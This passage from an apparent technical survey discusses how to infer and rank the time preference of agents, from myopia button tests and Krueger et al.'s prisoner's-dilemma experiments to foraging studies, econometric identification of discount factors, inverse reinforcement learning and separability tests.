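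*Open Problems with Myopia*, an essay posted by April 2021, proposes a test with a button that gives the agent +1 in the current episode and −10 in the next. A myopic agent that maximises its reward should press it. An agent that discounts exponentially should leave it alone if its discount factor from one episode to the next is above 0.1. An agent that leaves the button alone could therefore have almost any degree of patience.

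An agent might refrain from pressing the button even if it gives no weight to the next episode. The essay describes a myopic agent that expects its predecessor to have reasoned as it does. If it presses, its predecessor probably pressed too, and it gets 1 − 10 = −9. If it refrains, its predecessor probably refrained, and it gets 0, so refraining looks better. The agent might also have the goal of not pressing buttons. As the essay points out, any sequence of actions fits some myopic utility function, so the methods in this section work only if we know what the agent is rewarded for and can assume that it wants that reward.

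*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes a similar test on simple learning programs. Each program plays a prisoner's dilemma against its past self, so its reward depends on its current action and the previous one.

| Reward now | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last step | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last step | 1/2 | 0 |

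Cooperating always lowers the current reward by 1/2 and raises the next one by 1. An exponential agent should therefore cooperate if its discount factor γ is above 0.5. In the long run, steady cooperation earns 0 per step and steady defection earns −1/2.

Krueger and colleagues trained their agents with γ = 0, so each update used only the current reward. Each agent's policy was a single number that set its probability of defecting. An agent passed the test if it learned to defect and failed if it cooperated more often than it defected.

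With this ordinary training, agents almost never cooperated. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. Agents from large populations now often failed, especially when the intervals were short, because they cooperated even though γ was still 0.

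One reason is that selection works over a longer period than each learner's own updates. A learner that has been cooperating starts the last step of an interval in a better position, so it tends to score higher at selection. To check this, Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with another outer learning process that maximised total reward over each interval. Cooperation appeared only if the interval was longer than one step.

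Population-based training produced cooperation even with selection after every step. An example from the paper, continued for a few more steps, shows how. Suppose five learners cooperate and score 0, and then one starts to defect. It scores 1/2, because it cooperated the step before, and selection replaces another learner with a copy of it. The copy also scores 1/2 on its first step, but the original now scores −1/2. One step later both defectors score −1/2, and selection begins to replace them with cooperators. A defector outscores the cooperators only on its first step, so defection doesn't spread.

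Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from past rewards, sometimes failed without any outer process. If the agent were equally likely to have cooperated or defected on the previous step, defecting would have an average reward of 0 and cooperating −1/2, so the agent should defect. But an agent that usually repeats its last action mostly gets −1/2 when it defects, because it also defected the step before, and 0 when it cooperates, because it also cooperated the step before. It may then estimate about the same value for both actions.

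In 10 of 30 runs, the Q-learning agent cooperated most of the time, and both estimates stayed near −0.07. Longer runs of 50,000 steps showed the same pattern. The agent failed to learn to defect only when it started with a made-up memory of defecting twice and its first step counted as following cooperation.

These Q-learning agents cooperated even though their discount factor, γ, was 0, so they gave no weight to future reward. They credited the current action with a reward that the previous action had earned. An observer who saw only the cooperation would wrongly infer that γ was above 0.5.

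As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues propose context swapping, which trains several learners in separate copies of the environment and moves every learner to the next copy after each step. If a learner cooperates, the benefit goes to whichever learner arrives next, so selection no longer favours the one that made the sacrifice. Swapping reduced cooperation to near the level of ordinary training, although agents still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time with 10 learners and selection after every step. No Q-learning agent cooperated most of the time.

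Swapping can also help diagnose why an agent seems patient. If its apparent patience disappears when it trains this way, the training process was probably rewarding the sacrifice. In a simulated news recommender, however, population-based training improved accuracy but also changed users' interests more, and swapping did not noticeably reduce that change. The copies became less alike as their users changed, so a policy that suited one might not suit the next.

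### When a forager leaves a patch

The button and the prisoner's dilemma offer only two actions. Foraging tests can give a more precise estimate because they record how long an agent stays before leaving. The agent collects reward from a patch that slowly runs out, and must eventually walk to a fresh one, collecting nothing on the way. Leaving gives up reward now for more later, so a less patient agent should stay longer.

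According to Eric Charnov's marginal value theorem of 1976, an agent that doesn't discount should leave a patch when the patch's current reward falls to the average reward per step in the whole environment. Suppose the reward falls by about 1 per cent per step and the walk between patches takes 58 steps. If the agent spends T steps in each patch, its average reward is proportional to (1 − e^(−0.01T)) / (T + 58), which is highest when T is about 91.

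An exponential agent should instead maximise the discounted value of all its visits, which is proportional to

(1 − (γe^(−0.01))^T) / (1 − γ^(T+58)).

| Discount factor | 1 | 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best number of steps in the patch | 91 | 94 | 119 | 620 |

In *Adaptive patch foraging in deep reinforcement learning agents*, Wispinski, Butcher and colleagues (2022) tested 12 agents, three trained with each of four discount factors, in a simulated world with two patches that ran out at this rate. The patches were 6, 8, 10 or 12 metres apart. On average, the agents left a patch after 122 steps and took 58 steps to reach the other one.

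To find the discounted optimum, Wispinski and colleagues compared leaving at once with collecting one more reward first, at every step of a visit. In both cases, the agent would then alternate between patches and walks of fixed length for 5,000 steps. They looked for the visit length at which an agent that always stayed that long would be indifferent between the two options.

The agents stayed 15.8 steps longer than the undiscounted optimum but only 0.9 steps longer than the discounted one, and that 0.9-step gap is well within the margin of error. Agents with discount factors closer to 1 left sooner. Each extra 0.001 in the factor cut the overstay by about 2.8 steps, almost exactly the rate at which the best leaving time falls between 0.99 and 0.999 in the table.

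This is good evidence that training with a lower γ can make an agent measurably less patient, but it doesn't show that we could recover any one agent's γ. The agents stayed too long when the patches were 6 or 8 metres apart and left too early at 12 metres, and these errors partly cancel in the average of 0.9 steps. An observer would therefore infer a lower γ from the near patches than from the far ones. The method is also poor at telling very patient agents apart, because raising γ from 0.999 to 1 changes the best leaving time by only about 3 steps, roughly the standard error of the average over all 12 agents.

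Fonseca and colleagues' foraging experiment shows that leaving times also depend on how well an agent predicts. They compared their agent, which learns a model of its world, with two that learn only from the rewards of past actions. They found that the ability to anticipate, not reward maximisation alone, led to efficient leaving decisions. The agent with the world model had a discount factor of 0.995, lower than the 0.997 of one of the others. Someone who attributed every difference in leaving times to patience could easily rank these two in the wrong order.

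### Fitting a discount function to the moment of switching

The moment when an agent switches from one action to another can reveal the shape of its discount function. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl, 2022) presents a method for inferring that shape, which requires a known environment, known rewards and an agent that acts optimally. The old and new actions must have equal value at the instant of switching, so the method searches for the discount function that makes their values as close as possible at every observed switch.

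Schultheis and colleagues use the hyperbolic function (1 + t/b)^(−a), where t is the time since the start. The parameter a must be above 1, because otherwise a steady reward would have infinite value. This function can describe an agent that faces a constant risk of the rewards ending but doesn't know how large the risk is. The longer the rewards continue, the smaller the agent believes the risk to be, so it becomes more willing to invest.

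Suppose an agent can spend each unit of income at once or invest it for an interest payment of 5 per cent per period for ever. At time t, a steady payment of 1 per period is worth (b + t)/(a − 1) to the agent. Investing is worthwhile once 0.05 · (b + t)/(a − 1) reaches 1, so the agent switches from spending to investing at

t = 20(a − 1) − b.

An agent with a = 2 and b = 10 and one with a = 3 and b = 30 both switch at time 10, so one switching time isn't enough to distinguish them. At 4 per cent interest, the first switches at time 15 and the second at time 20, so observations at two interest rates are enough to find both parameters. An exponential agent either always invests or never does in this problem, so each interest rate again gives only an interval of possible parameter values.

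Schultheis and colleagues tried the method on two simulated problems, one about investing and one about moving along a line towards a near or a distant reward. They computed when agents with known parameters would switch and added random noise to those times. In both problems, the best-fitting parameters were close to the true ones. The simulated agents were optimal and had a discount function of the assumed form, so the experiment shows that the method works when its assumptions hold. The method also assumes that the agent keeps measuring time from the start. An agent that restarts its discount function at every moment, like the procrastinator in the 2017 experiment, would need a different model.

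*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) allows for imperfect agents. Three open language models played games of one to five rounds, in which each player could contribute to a common good or use up a shared resource. The prompt gave the model the fixed rule its partner followed. Each model faced 500 versions of every game, and the researchers fitted its discount factor together with several other features of its behaviour, such as its concern for the partner and its tendency to repeat itself.

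One of these features is the probability that the model's decision depends only on the current round. This can look like discounting, but varying the stakes distinguishes the two. Suppose a model can give up some reward now to gain 1 next round. A model with a discount factor of 0.5 makes the trade whenever the amount given up is below 0.5 and never when it is above. A model that doesn't discount but ignores the future half the time makes the trade in about half of all cases, whether the amount is 0.4 or 0.6. Testing only 0.5 couldn't distinguish them, because the first model would be indifferent and might also make the trade half the time.

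The fitted behaviour predicted choices in held-out versions of the games and, to some extent, from one game to another. Answers to separate questionnaires were much worse predictors. In the questionnaires, all three models valued the partner's payoff about as much as their own, but in the games they gave it almost no weight. The questionnaires involved no delay, so this comparison concerned generosity rather than patience, but it is still a reason to check whether a model that answers that it would wait for $120 also waits when it has to act.

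The games last at most five rounds, so they cannot show how a model treats a delay of more than four rounds. The prior assumptions also favour discount factors near 1, which affects the estimates most when the choices contain little information about delay. Abels and colleagues mention a 2026 study by Cook and colleagues that inferred discounting from how language models search for a job. Job search can run for many more rounds, but inferring patience from it also requires knowing what each model believes about future offers.

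## Why behaviour may not separate patience from goals

To infer a discount factor from an agent's actions, an observer must know which rewards the agent is after. Otherwise, a single choice has several explanations. Suppose an agent takes 1 unit of something now over 2 units next period. If it values 2 units twice as much as 1, its discount factor is below 0.5. If it has little use for a second unit and values 2 units only 1.1 times as much as 1, any discount factor below about 0.91 explains the choice. If it would rather have 1 unit than 2, it might not discount at all.

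### Any discount factor fits the same choices

Economists met this problem when they estimated models of repeated decisions, such as a bus company's decisions about when to replace engines. John Rust in 1994, and Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar in 2002, proved that an observer cannot determine the discount factor in such models from choices alone. This is true even if the observer knows how likely the agent is to take each action in each situation and where each action is likely to lead.

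Aguirregabiria, Collard-Wexler and Ryan (2021), in *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization*, list the assumptions:

- The observer sees everything that matters to the agent except random private shocks to its payoffs.
- These shocks simply add to the payoff of each action.
- The observer knows how the shocks are distributed.
- The shocks affect the next situation only through the action the agent takes.

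Even when the agent discounts exponentially and has correct expectations, every discount factor γ with 0 ≤ γ < 1 fits the data perfectly with a suitable payoff function.

The choice probabilities show how much more the agent values one action than another. This difference is the difference in immediate payoff plus γ times the difference in the value of what follows. If we change γ, we can always change the immediate payoffs to keep the total, and so the choice probabilities, the same.

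For example, suppose an agent in situation A can stop, which ends the problem with a payoff of 0, or go on to situation B. Under the usual assumption about the shocks, the logarithm of the odds of going on equals the value of going on minus the value of stopping. The value of arriving at B is −ln q, where q is the probability that the agent stops there. If the agent goes on from A half the time and stops at B 20 per cent of the time, then

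0 = u(A) + γ · 1.61,

where u(A) is the immediate payoff of going on from A. With γ = 0.9, going on costs the agent 1.45, which it accepts for the sake of reaching B. With γ = 0, going on costs nothing and the agent ignores B. Both agents behave identically.

Abbring and Daljord (2019), in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, give a short general proof that any discount factor γ can fit the same choices. They pick any γ and set the payoff of one reference action to zero everywhere. The choice probabilities then determine the total value of every action. Subtracting the discounted value of the future leaves the one payoff function that fits.

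Most applied studies therefore fix the discount factor in advance, usually between 0.9 and 0.99 (Hao, Kasahara and Shimotsu, 2026, *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function*). Studies that estimate it often find lower values. We can't compare the patience of two populations by comparing factors that researchers assumed.

### Changing the future but not the present

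The remedy is to compare two situations in which an action has the same immediate payoff but different consequences later. Suppose going on from another situation, A′, pays the same as going on from A but leads to C, where the agent stops half the time. Arriving at C is worth 0.69. If the agent goes on from A′ only 30 per cent of the time, its log odds there are −0.85. Subtracting the equation for A′ from the equation for A removes the unknown payoff:

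0.85 = γ · (1.61 − 0.69), so γ is about 0.92.

Economists call the assumption of equal payoffs an exclusion restriction. Amy Finkelstein and colleagues used one to study drug purchases under an American insurance scheme. Patients paid 25 per cent of the cost until their yearly spending reached $2,510, and then the full cost up to $5,726. A myopic patient would cut back only after passing $2,510, while a forward-looking one would start earlier. The exclusion restriction here is that a drug does a patient as much good when spending is just below $2,510 as when it is further away.

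The estimate is only as accurate as this assumption. In the example above, if continuing from A yields 0.3 more than continuing from A′, the same choices imply a γ of 0.60.

Abbring and Daljord derive a condition that covers longer chains of consequences. For one action in two situations x and y with equal immediate payoffs, it is

ln(p(x)/p₀(x)) − ln(p(y)/p₀(y)) = γ · D · (I − γQ₀)⁻¹ · m.

Here p is the probability of the action and p₀ is that of the reference action, whose payoff is zero everywhere. The action's effect on each next situation is the probability of reaching it under the action minus the probability under the reference action. D lists these effects in x minus those in y. Q₀ gives the probabilities of moving between situations under the reference action, I is the identity matrix, and m lists −ln p₀ for every situation. The product (I − γQ₀)⁻¹ · m gives the value of each situation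 to an agent with discount factor γ.

The change in the agent's log odds equals how much it cares about the next period, given by the discount factor γ, multiplied by how much the next period differs. Because γ also affects the size of that difference, several values of γ can satisfy the equation. In one of the paper's examples, with three situations, the log odds differ by 0.04, and γ could be either 0.34 or 0.95. An agent with the lower factor gives little weight to a difference of 0.12 between the two futures, while an agent with the higher factor gives almost full weight to a difference that is only 0.04 because later consequences mostly cancel the earlier ones.

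Abbring and Daljord prove that only finitely many discount factors can fit the agent's behaviour, leaving aside values arbitrarily close to 1. The proof requires that the agent's log odds differ between the two situations or that D · m is not zero. Only one factor fits if taking the reference action next period erases the effects of the current choice, as replacing a bus engine does. Otherwise, a second pair of situations may eliminate the false solutions. If factors of 0.34 and 0.95 both still fit an agent's behaviour, that agent can't be ranked against one with a factor of 0.6.

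A known last period can also serve as an exclusion restriction. In the last period the agent has no future to consider, so its choices reveal its immediate payoffs. If the same actions have the same payoffs one period earlier, any difference in behaviour must come from the agent taking the future into account. This method suits software agents that act in episodes of fixed length, as long as they can tell which step is the last.

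Exclusion restrictions are partly testable, because some choice data are inconsistent with a restriction whatever the discount factor. But a false restriction may still fit the data and yield the wrong discount factor. Abbring and Daljord cite a result by Andriy Norets and Xun Tang that if the observer knows almost nothing about the distribution of the shocks, every discount factor again fits the data.

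### Present bias and bounds on the discount factor

Quasi-hyperbolic agents have two unknown parameters, β and δ. Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov study sophisticated agents of this kind in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2020, released in 2025). They prove that, given suitable payoffs, any β and δ can fit the choices, and that two exclusion restrictions usually leave only finitely many possible pairs of β and δ.

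In practice, the data give a good estimate of the product βδ but poor estimates of β and δ separately, because the two parameters play almost interchangeable roles in the equations. This can hide a difference in patience. An agent with β = 0.7 and δ = 0.9 and an agent with β = 0.9 and δ = 0.7 both give the next period a weight of 0.63, but at a delay of five periods their weights are 0.41 and 0.15. The agent with the higher δ is more patient in the ratio order, but an observer who knew only the product would rank them equally. Abbring and colleagues suggest looking instead at whether agents change their minds and whether they choose to restrict their own later options.

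Sometimes we know the shape of the payoffs but don't know of any two that are equal. Suppose we know only that going on from A pays at least as much as going on from A′. Part of the 0.85 difference in log odds may then come from the payoffs, so γ is at most 0.92. Hao and colleagues develop this idea for payoffs that rise with some variable, rise more and more slowly, or grow in proportion to it. Inequalities like these give bounds on the discount factor, whereas equalities typically leave a few possible values.

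They applied the method to crop choices in Story County, Iowa, from 2012 to 2023, assuming only that a crop's payoff rises with its market profitability. For fields where farmers planted corn after corn about 40 per cent of the time, the discount factor then had to lie between 0.681 and 0.848. Such intervals can rank two agents if they don't overlap. For example, if another group of farmers had an interval from 0.87 to 0.95, their discount factor would be higher, even though neither factor is known exactly.

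### Inferring rewards from a policy

Machine learning researchers face the same problem when they use inverse reinforcement learning to try to infer an agent's rewards, rather than its patience, from its policy. They usually assume the agent's discount factor.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study agents that get a small bonus for acting randomly, so that they take every action with some probability. For any discount factor γ and any values v that we care to assign to the states, exactly one reward function produces the observed policy π:

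r(s, a) = v(s) + λ ln π(a|s) − γ · (expected v of the next state),

where λ sets the size of the bonus. With 10 states and 4 actions there are 40 unknown rewards, but the policy supplies only 30 independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1. Ten numbers stay free even if we know γ.

Cao and colleagues show that we can recover the rewards, up to a constant, by watching agents with the same rewards act under two different discount factors or in sufficiently different environments. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives exact conditions for this. Both results require the observer to know the discount factors, so we can't use them to tell who is more patient.

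The observer must also make an assumption about how the agent turns rewards into actions. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, compare three such assumptions for agents with any discount function. The agent may be naive, sophisticated or resolute. A resolute agent carries out the plan that looked best at the start.

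In one example, an agent can buy a gym membership (−1) or go home (0). After buying, it can exercise (−16) and then enjoy the benefits (+30), or go home. The agent multiplies a reward t steps away by 1/(1+t), so the first three weights are 1, 1/2 and 1/3.

| Plan | Value at the start | Value at the gym |
|---|---|---|
| Go home without buying | 0 | – |
| Buy, then go home | −1 | 0 |
| Buy, exercise, enjoy | −1 − 8 + 10 = 1 | −16 + 15 = −1 |

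The resolute agent buys and exercises. The naive agent buys, expecting to exercise, and then goes home. The sophisticated agent knows it would go home from the gym, so it never buys.

All three agents have the same goals and the same discount function, but an observer who assumes exponential discounting would explain them differently. With the true rewards, an exponential agent buys and exercises if its discount factor is above 0.59, so the resolute agent would seem patient and the sophisticated one impatient. The naive agent buys and then goes home, which no exponential agent with these rewards would do. But if the observer doesn't know the rewards, they could mistake the naive agent for an exponential agent with a discount factor of 0.5 that likes owning a membership.

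Suppose now that we know the agent is sophisticated and know its discount function. The table gives two sets of rewards that still produce the same behaviour.

| Reward for | Buying | Exercising | Enjoying the benefits | Going home from the gym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | −1 | −16 | 30 | 0 |
| Alternative agent | 6.5 | −16 | 0 | −15 |

At the gym, the alternative agent values exercising at −16 and going home at −15, so going home is better by 1, as before. At the start, buying is worth 6.5 − 7.5 = −1, also as before. But an exponential agent with a discount factor of 0.9 should buy and exercise under the original rewards, for a total of 8.9, and stay away under the alternative rewards, because buying is then worth 6.5 − 13.5 = −7.

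Skalse and Abate prove general versions of this for environments where every episode ends within a fixed number of steps. They assume that the observer knows the agent's discount function and that the agent usually, but not always, takes the action with the highest value. For naive and sophisticated agents, two reward functions then produce the same policy exactly when, in each state, replacing one with the other changes the value of every action by the same amount.

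Their second result applies to all three kinds of agent and gives conditions under which we can't predict what an agent with the same rewards but a different discount function would do. If the two functions give the next step different weights, the prediction fails in any environment where some action affects the chance of reaching some later state before the episode ends. It fails because, for every reward function, another one fits the observed policy equally well but implies a different policy under the new discount function. If the functions differ only at longer delays, and an episode could last that long, they prove only that the prediction fails in at least one environment.

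Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite impossibility results by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann for inferring an agent's rewards and its way of choosing together. A method that favours the simplest joint explanation can always settle on a degenerate one.

### Which rankings survive

Suppose first that Ann and Ben have the same unknown reward function. Ben takes X now, and Ann waits for Y next period. If both outcomes are good, Ann gives the next period more weight than Ben does, whatever X and Y are worth. If both are bad, Ben gives it more weight. For instance, if X is worth −1 and Y is worth −1.5, Ben takes X now because his weight on the next period is above 2/3, and Ann waits for Y because hers is below 2/3. We therefore need to know whether the outcomes are good or bad for the agents, but not how good or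 bad.

Quah and Strulovici's test of who quits first also works when the payoffs are unknown, as long as both agents have the same payoffs and the other conditions hold.

Full policies in one environment can be less informative than such targeted choices. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2024) studies agents that share a reward function but have different discount factors. The observer knows neither the reward function nor the discount factors. In a small test environment with two agents, every pair of discount factors fit the agents' policies under some reward function, so the policies couldn't even show which agent had the higher factor. With more than two agents, usually only a small set of discount factors fit.

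If Ann and Ben may have different reward functions, we can't rank their discount factors from their policies alone. Under the assumptions of Rust's result, we can give Ann a factor of 0.9 and Ben 0.5, or the other way round, and find payoffs for each that fit their policies perfectly. Benoît and Ok's orderings still apply if we can offer both agents the same reward streams, because they refer only to choices. They predict who will wait, but Ben may require a larger premium to wait only because he has little use for a larger reward.

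Direct choices over dated outcomes can separate patience from goals, even when the agents' goals differ, because utilities cancel out of the direct method's comparisons. This method too depends on an exclusion restriction, the assumption that an outcome is worth the same to the agent whenever it arrives.

### An experiment for agents with unknown goals

The following design uses the same cancellation and needs only one outcome per agent.

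1. Find an outcome X that the agent wants, by offering X or nothing in the same period. Ann's X may differ from Ben's.
2. Offer a choice between X now with probability p, and X for certain after t periods. Adjust p until the agent is indifferent.
3. Repeat this for several delays, including choices where both dates are in the future.
4. Repeat the test with other outcomes and on other starting dates.

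If the agent maximises expected utility and getting nothing has utility 0, it is indifferent between a chance p of getting X now and getting X for certain after delay t when p · u(X) = d(t) · u(X), where d(t) is the weight it gives to delay t. The value of X cancels, so p = d(t). The results in the table are invented.

| Delay in periods | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's indifference probability | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
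| Ben's indifference probability | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Ann's divided by Ben's | 1.13 | 1.33 | 1.63 |

The values in the last row rise with delay, so Ann is more patient than Ben in the ratio order at these delays, even if they want entirely different things.

Gambles within a single period can then clarify the choice between 1 unit now and 2 next period. Suppose the agent is indifferent between 1 unit for certain and a 0.8 chance of 2 units. Two units are then worth 1.25 times as much to it as one. If its weight on the next period is 0.75, the later reward is worth 0.75 × 1.25 ≈ 0.94 times as much as the earlier one, so it takes the 1. An agent with the same weight and linear utility would wait, because the later reward would be worth 1.5 times as much.

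Choices between two future dates provide a check. Ann should be indifferent between getting X for certain at delay 4 and getting X at delay 2 with probability 0.65/0.80, or about 0.81. Testing several outcomes provides another check. If X loses 5 per cent of its appeal each period for reasons unrelated to patience, an agent that doesn't discount will seem to have a discount factor of 0.95, but only for X. Varying the starting date will show whether the loss of appeal speeds up or slows down. If everything the agent wants loses appeal at the same constant rate, no choice can distinguish that loss from discounting.

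If an agent can't read offers, the experimenter can build them into its environment, for example as a door that leads to X with probability p and a corridor that always leads there after t steps. Experimenters control such environments completely. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) shows that an experimenter who can choose where each action leads can recover an agent's rewards as fully as theory allows, with a small number of experiments. The agent must know the probabilities and trust that the later X will come. If it doesn't weigh outcomes by their probabilities, the direct method is the better choice.

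A further offer can reveal how the agent deals with its own changes of mind. In the gym example, the experimenter could sell a membership that forces the buyer to exercise. The sophisticated agent would pay up to 1 extra for it, because it would otherwise stay at home and get 0. The naive and resolute agents would pay nothing extra, since both expect to exercise anyway. The experimenter can then distinguish those two with an ordinary membership, which only the resolute agent uses.

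## Whether the orderings hold for learned policies that do not separate reward from time

The experiment with gambles over a single outcome recovers an agent's discount function, but a trained policy may not have one. How much it gives up for a later reward may depend on what else the agent receives, where it is, or what happened to it before. The orderings may not mean anything for such an agent, and it may not have the kind of preferences they compare.

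### Ranking agents without a discount function

Benoît and Ok define their three orderings without assuming separable preferences. To see how this works, let Ann rank two-period streams (x₀, x₁) by U and Ben by V:

U = x₀ + 0.7x₁

V = x₀ + 0.8x₁ + 0.1x₀x₁

Because of the last term, getting more in one period makes a unit in the other period worth more to Ben. With a baseline of x now and y next period, he needs (1 + 0.1y)/(0.8 + 0.1x) units next period for each unit he gives up now. Ann always needs 1/0.7, or about 1.43.

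| Baseline (now, next period) | Ann needs | Ben needs |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1.43 | 1.25 |
| (10, 10) | 1.43 | 1.11 |
| (10, 0) | 1.43 | 0.56 |
| (0, 10) | 1.43 | 2.50 |

Ben is more patient on dated rewards, since he gives up 100 now for anything above 125 later, while Ann wants more than 142.9. He is also more patient on flat baselines, where he never needs more than 1.25 later for each unit he gives up now. The same ratios decide which payments the two would postpone, so Ann is more impatient in the technical sense. On the baseline (0, 10), however, Ben needs 2.5 and Ann waits more readily, so the "more delay averse" ordering cannot rank them. If their baselines always lie between 10 and 15 in both periods, Ben never needs more than 1.39 and is always more patient.

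Some other non-separable agents can be ranked on every baseline. Preferences are recursive if the value of a stream depends only on today's reward and the value of everything after it. Suppose Ann's value is today's reward plus 0.9 times the value of the rest. Ben's is today's reward plus 0.8 times the first 100 units of the rest's value and 0.6 times anything above that, so he gives less weight to extra future reward when he already expects a lot. His trade-off between today and tomorrow therefore depends on what arrives the day after, which separability rules out.

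Ben is still more delay averse than Ann. If Ann prefers getting a in one period to getting b in the next, then a is at least 0.9b. The later reward adds at most 0.8b to Ben's value, so he prefers a too. Repeating this argument gives the same result for longer delays.

Benoît and Ok left the general recursive case open. Mutlu later gave a rule for transforming a recursive utility function, which need not be differentiable, into one that represents a more delay averse agent. In *About delay aversion*, Bastianello and Chateauneuf (2016) define a preference for earlier satisfaction in models where the weight on a period can depend on the rest of the stream. They ask when an agent has this preference, not which of two agents has it more strongly.

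### What the agent's choices have to satisfy

A designer's goals may satisfy every axiom of rational choice while the policy trained on them does not. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) distinguishes requirements on goals from properties of the agent that pursues them. The orderings compare agents, so we have to test the agents rather than the designer's goals.

The definitions require few assumptions about the agents. "Whenever Ann takes the earlier gain, so does Ben" makes sense for any two agents that make choices. The relation is also transitive, however incoherent the agents are. If Ben takes the earlier gain whenever Ann does, and Carl does whenever Ben does, then Carl does whenever Ann does. The theorems and the shortcuts in testing require stronger assumptions.

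The agent must have a preference between any two streams, even ones its environment could never produce, which is a strange demand to make of a policy. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, notes that it makes no sense for a chess program to evaluate an impossible sequence of moves, such as e4 played over and over. A policy also always does something, so its action doesn't prove that it has a preference. If it picks each of two streams half the time, we can add a little to one of them. An indifferent agent should start to favour the improved stream. If the agent still splits its choices evenly, though it notices the same improvement elsewhere, it probably doesn't rank the two at all.

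Transitivity matters whenever we infer one choice from others. Suppose an agent takes the larger reward if the dates are one period apart, and the sooner reward if they are further apart. It prefers 110 at delay 1 to 100 now, and 120 at delay 2 to 110 at delay 1, but it prefers 100 now to 120 at delay 2. If we test it only on neighbouring dates, it looks more patient than a linear agent with a discount factor of 0.9, which needs 111.1 to give up 100 now and wait one period. Over two periods, the linear agent waits for anything above 123.5, but this agent won't wait for any amount. We can check for such cycles by offering all three pairs. Tak and colleagues tested language models for completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence, and found that models complied more often when they reasoned before answering. Their decision tasks mostly concern risk, so we can't infer from the scores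 how the same models would rank reward streams.

The orderings hold only if the agent prefers more reward to less in every period. One check is to offer it two streams that are identical except that one gives more reward at some date, and see whether it chooses that one. Another is to offer a choice between an earlier and a later reward, raise the later one step by step, and see whether the agent switches to waiting once and keeps waiting. If it switches back, it has no single required premium for waiting.

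A myopic agent cares only about immediate reward, so it is indifferent between 100 at delay 1 and 105 at delay 2. An agent with linear utility and a discount factor of 0.9 strictly prefers the 100. Benoît and Ok's definition requires the more delay averse agent to share the other's strict preferences for earlier rewards, so the myopic agent does not count as more delay averse, even though it would never give up any immediate reward for a later one. Their assumption that every period matters excludes such agents. For software that may well be myopic, it is better to compare only choices where the earlier reward is immediate, and to report separately that the agent is indifferent between delayed rewards.

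Preferences must also be continuous. An agent might treat 1,000 as a special number and wait for 1,000 but not for 999, without being indifferent at any amount in between. The required-premium test still works in this case because it needs only the point where the agent switches, but the proof that extends choices between two gains to whole plans fails. We can look for jumps by narrowing the gap around each switching point and checking whether the same amount causes a switch in unrelated choices, although no finite number of choices can establish continuity.

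Finally, the agent's choice must depend on the streams, not on how they are presented. We can test this by reversing the order of the options, writing "seven days" for "one week", splitting a payment of 120 into two payments of 60 on the same date, or putting the reward behind a different door. Rios-Sialer and colleagues found that reversing the order alone reversed some models' choices. If such changes alter the agent's choice, it has no preference over streams for the orderings to compare.

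### A cancellation test for separability

The ratio order, the direct method and the tests that compare discount functions all rely on separability. The basic test of separability is whether the choice between two options stays the same when something common to both changes.

If we add 0.6x₂ to V, Ben has a third period, and we can offer him 10 at delay 1 or 15 at delay 2. If he gets nothing now, the options are worth 8 and 9, so he waits for the 15. If he gets 10 now whichever he picks, they are worth 28 and 19, so he takes the earlier one. A separable agent couldn't switch like this, because the 10 now would add the same value to both options.

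With only two periods, there is no other period to hold fixed, so a non-separable agent is harder to detect. For example, Ben's original V satisfies (x₀ + 8)(x₁ + 10) = 10V + 80, so the sum ln(x₀ + 8) + ln(x₁ + 10) gives the same ranking. This is a sum over periods, but the utility function differs between them, whereas a separable agent has one utility function and changes only its weight.

To expose the difference, we find two increases that count equally now and check whether they also count equally next period. Ben is indifferent between (0, 10) and (8, 0), and between (8, 10) and (24, 0). Going from 0 to 8 now therefore makes up for losing 10 next period, and so does going from 8 to 24 now. He is also indifferent between (6.4, 0) and (0, 8), so going from 0 to 8 next period makes up for losing 6.4 now. If his preferences were separable, going from 8 to 24 next period would also make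 up for that loss, and he would be indifferent between (6.4, 8) and (0, 24). He instead prefers (0, 24), which he values at 19.2, to (6.4, 8), which he values at 17.9.

A separate cancellation test applies to dated rewards. Suppose an agent is indifferent between 90 now and 100 at delay 1, and between 81 now and 100 at delay 2. If it values a dated reward as a time weight multiplied by a utility, it must also be indifferent between 81 at delay 1 and 90 at delay 2. An agent that discounts 100 by a factor of 0.9 per period, but 81 and 90 by a factor of 0.8, shows the first two indifferences but prefers 81 at delay 1, which it values at 64.8, to 90 at delay 2, which it values at 57.6.

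People often do not separate reward from time. Ericson and Noor rejected separable discounting for 68 per cent of their sample, in favour of a model where discounting depends on the size of the reward. When they imposed separability, more than half of the sample appeared to be exponential discounters. A good fit to a familiar discounting curve is therefore weak evidence that an agent separates reward from time.

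### When discounting depends on the state

Reinforcement learning usually fixes one discount factor for all situations. Pitis shows that a rational agent need not have one. From seven axioms, Pitis derives

value of acting now = reward(s, a) + Γ(s, a) · (expected value of what follows),

where s is the state, a the action and Γ(s, a) a discount factor that depends on both. Γ may even exceed 1 in places, as long as the far future eventually stops mattering. *Dynamic Programming* (2024), a textbook, lets the factor depend on the next state as well, and the standard results about optimal policies carry over if the factor never exceeds some bound below 1.

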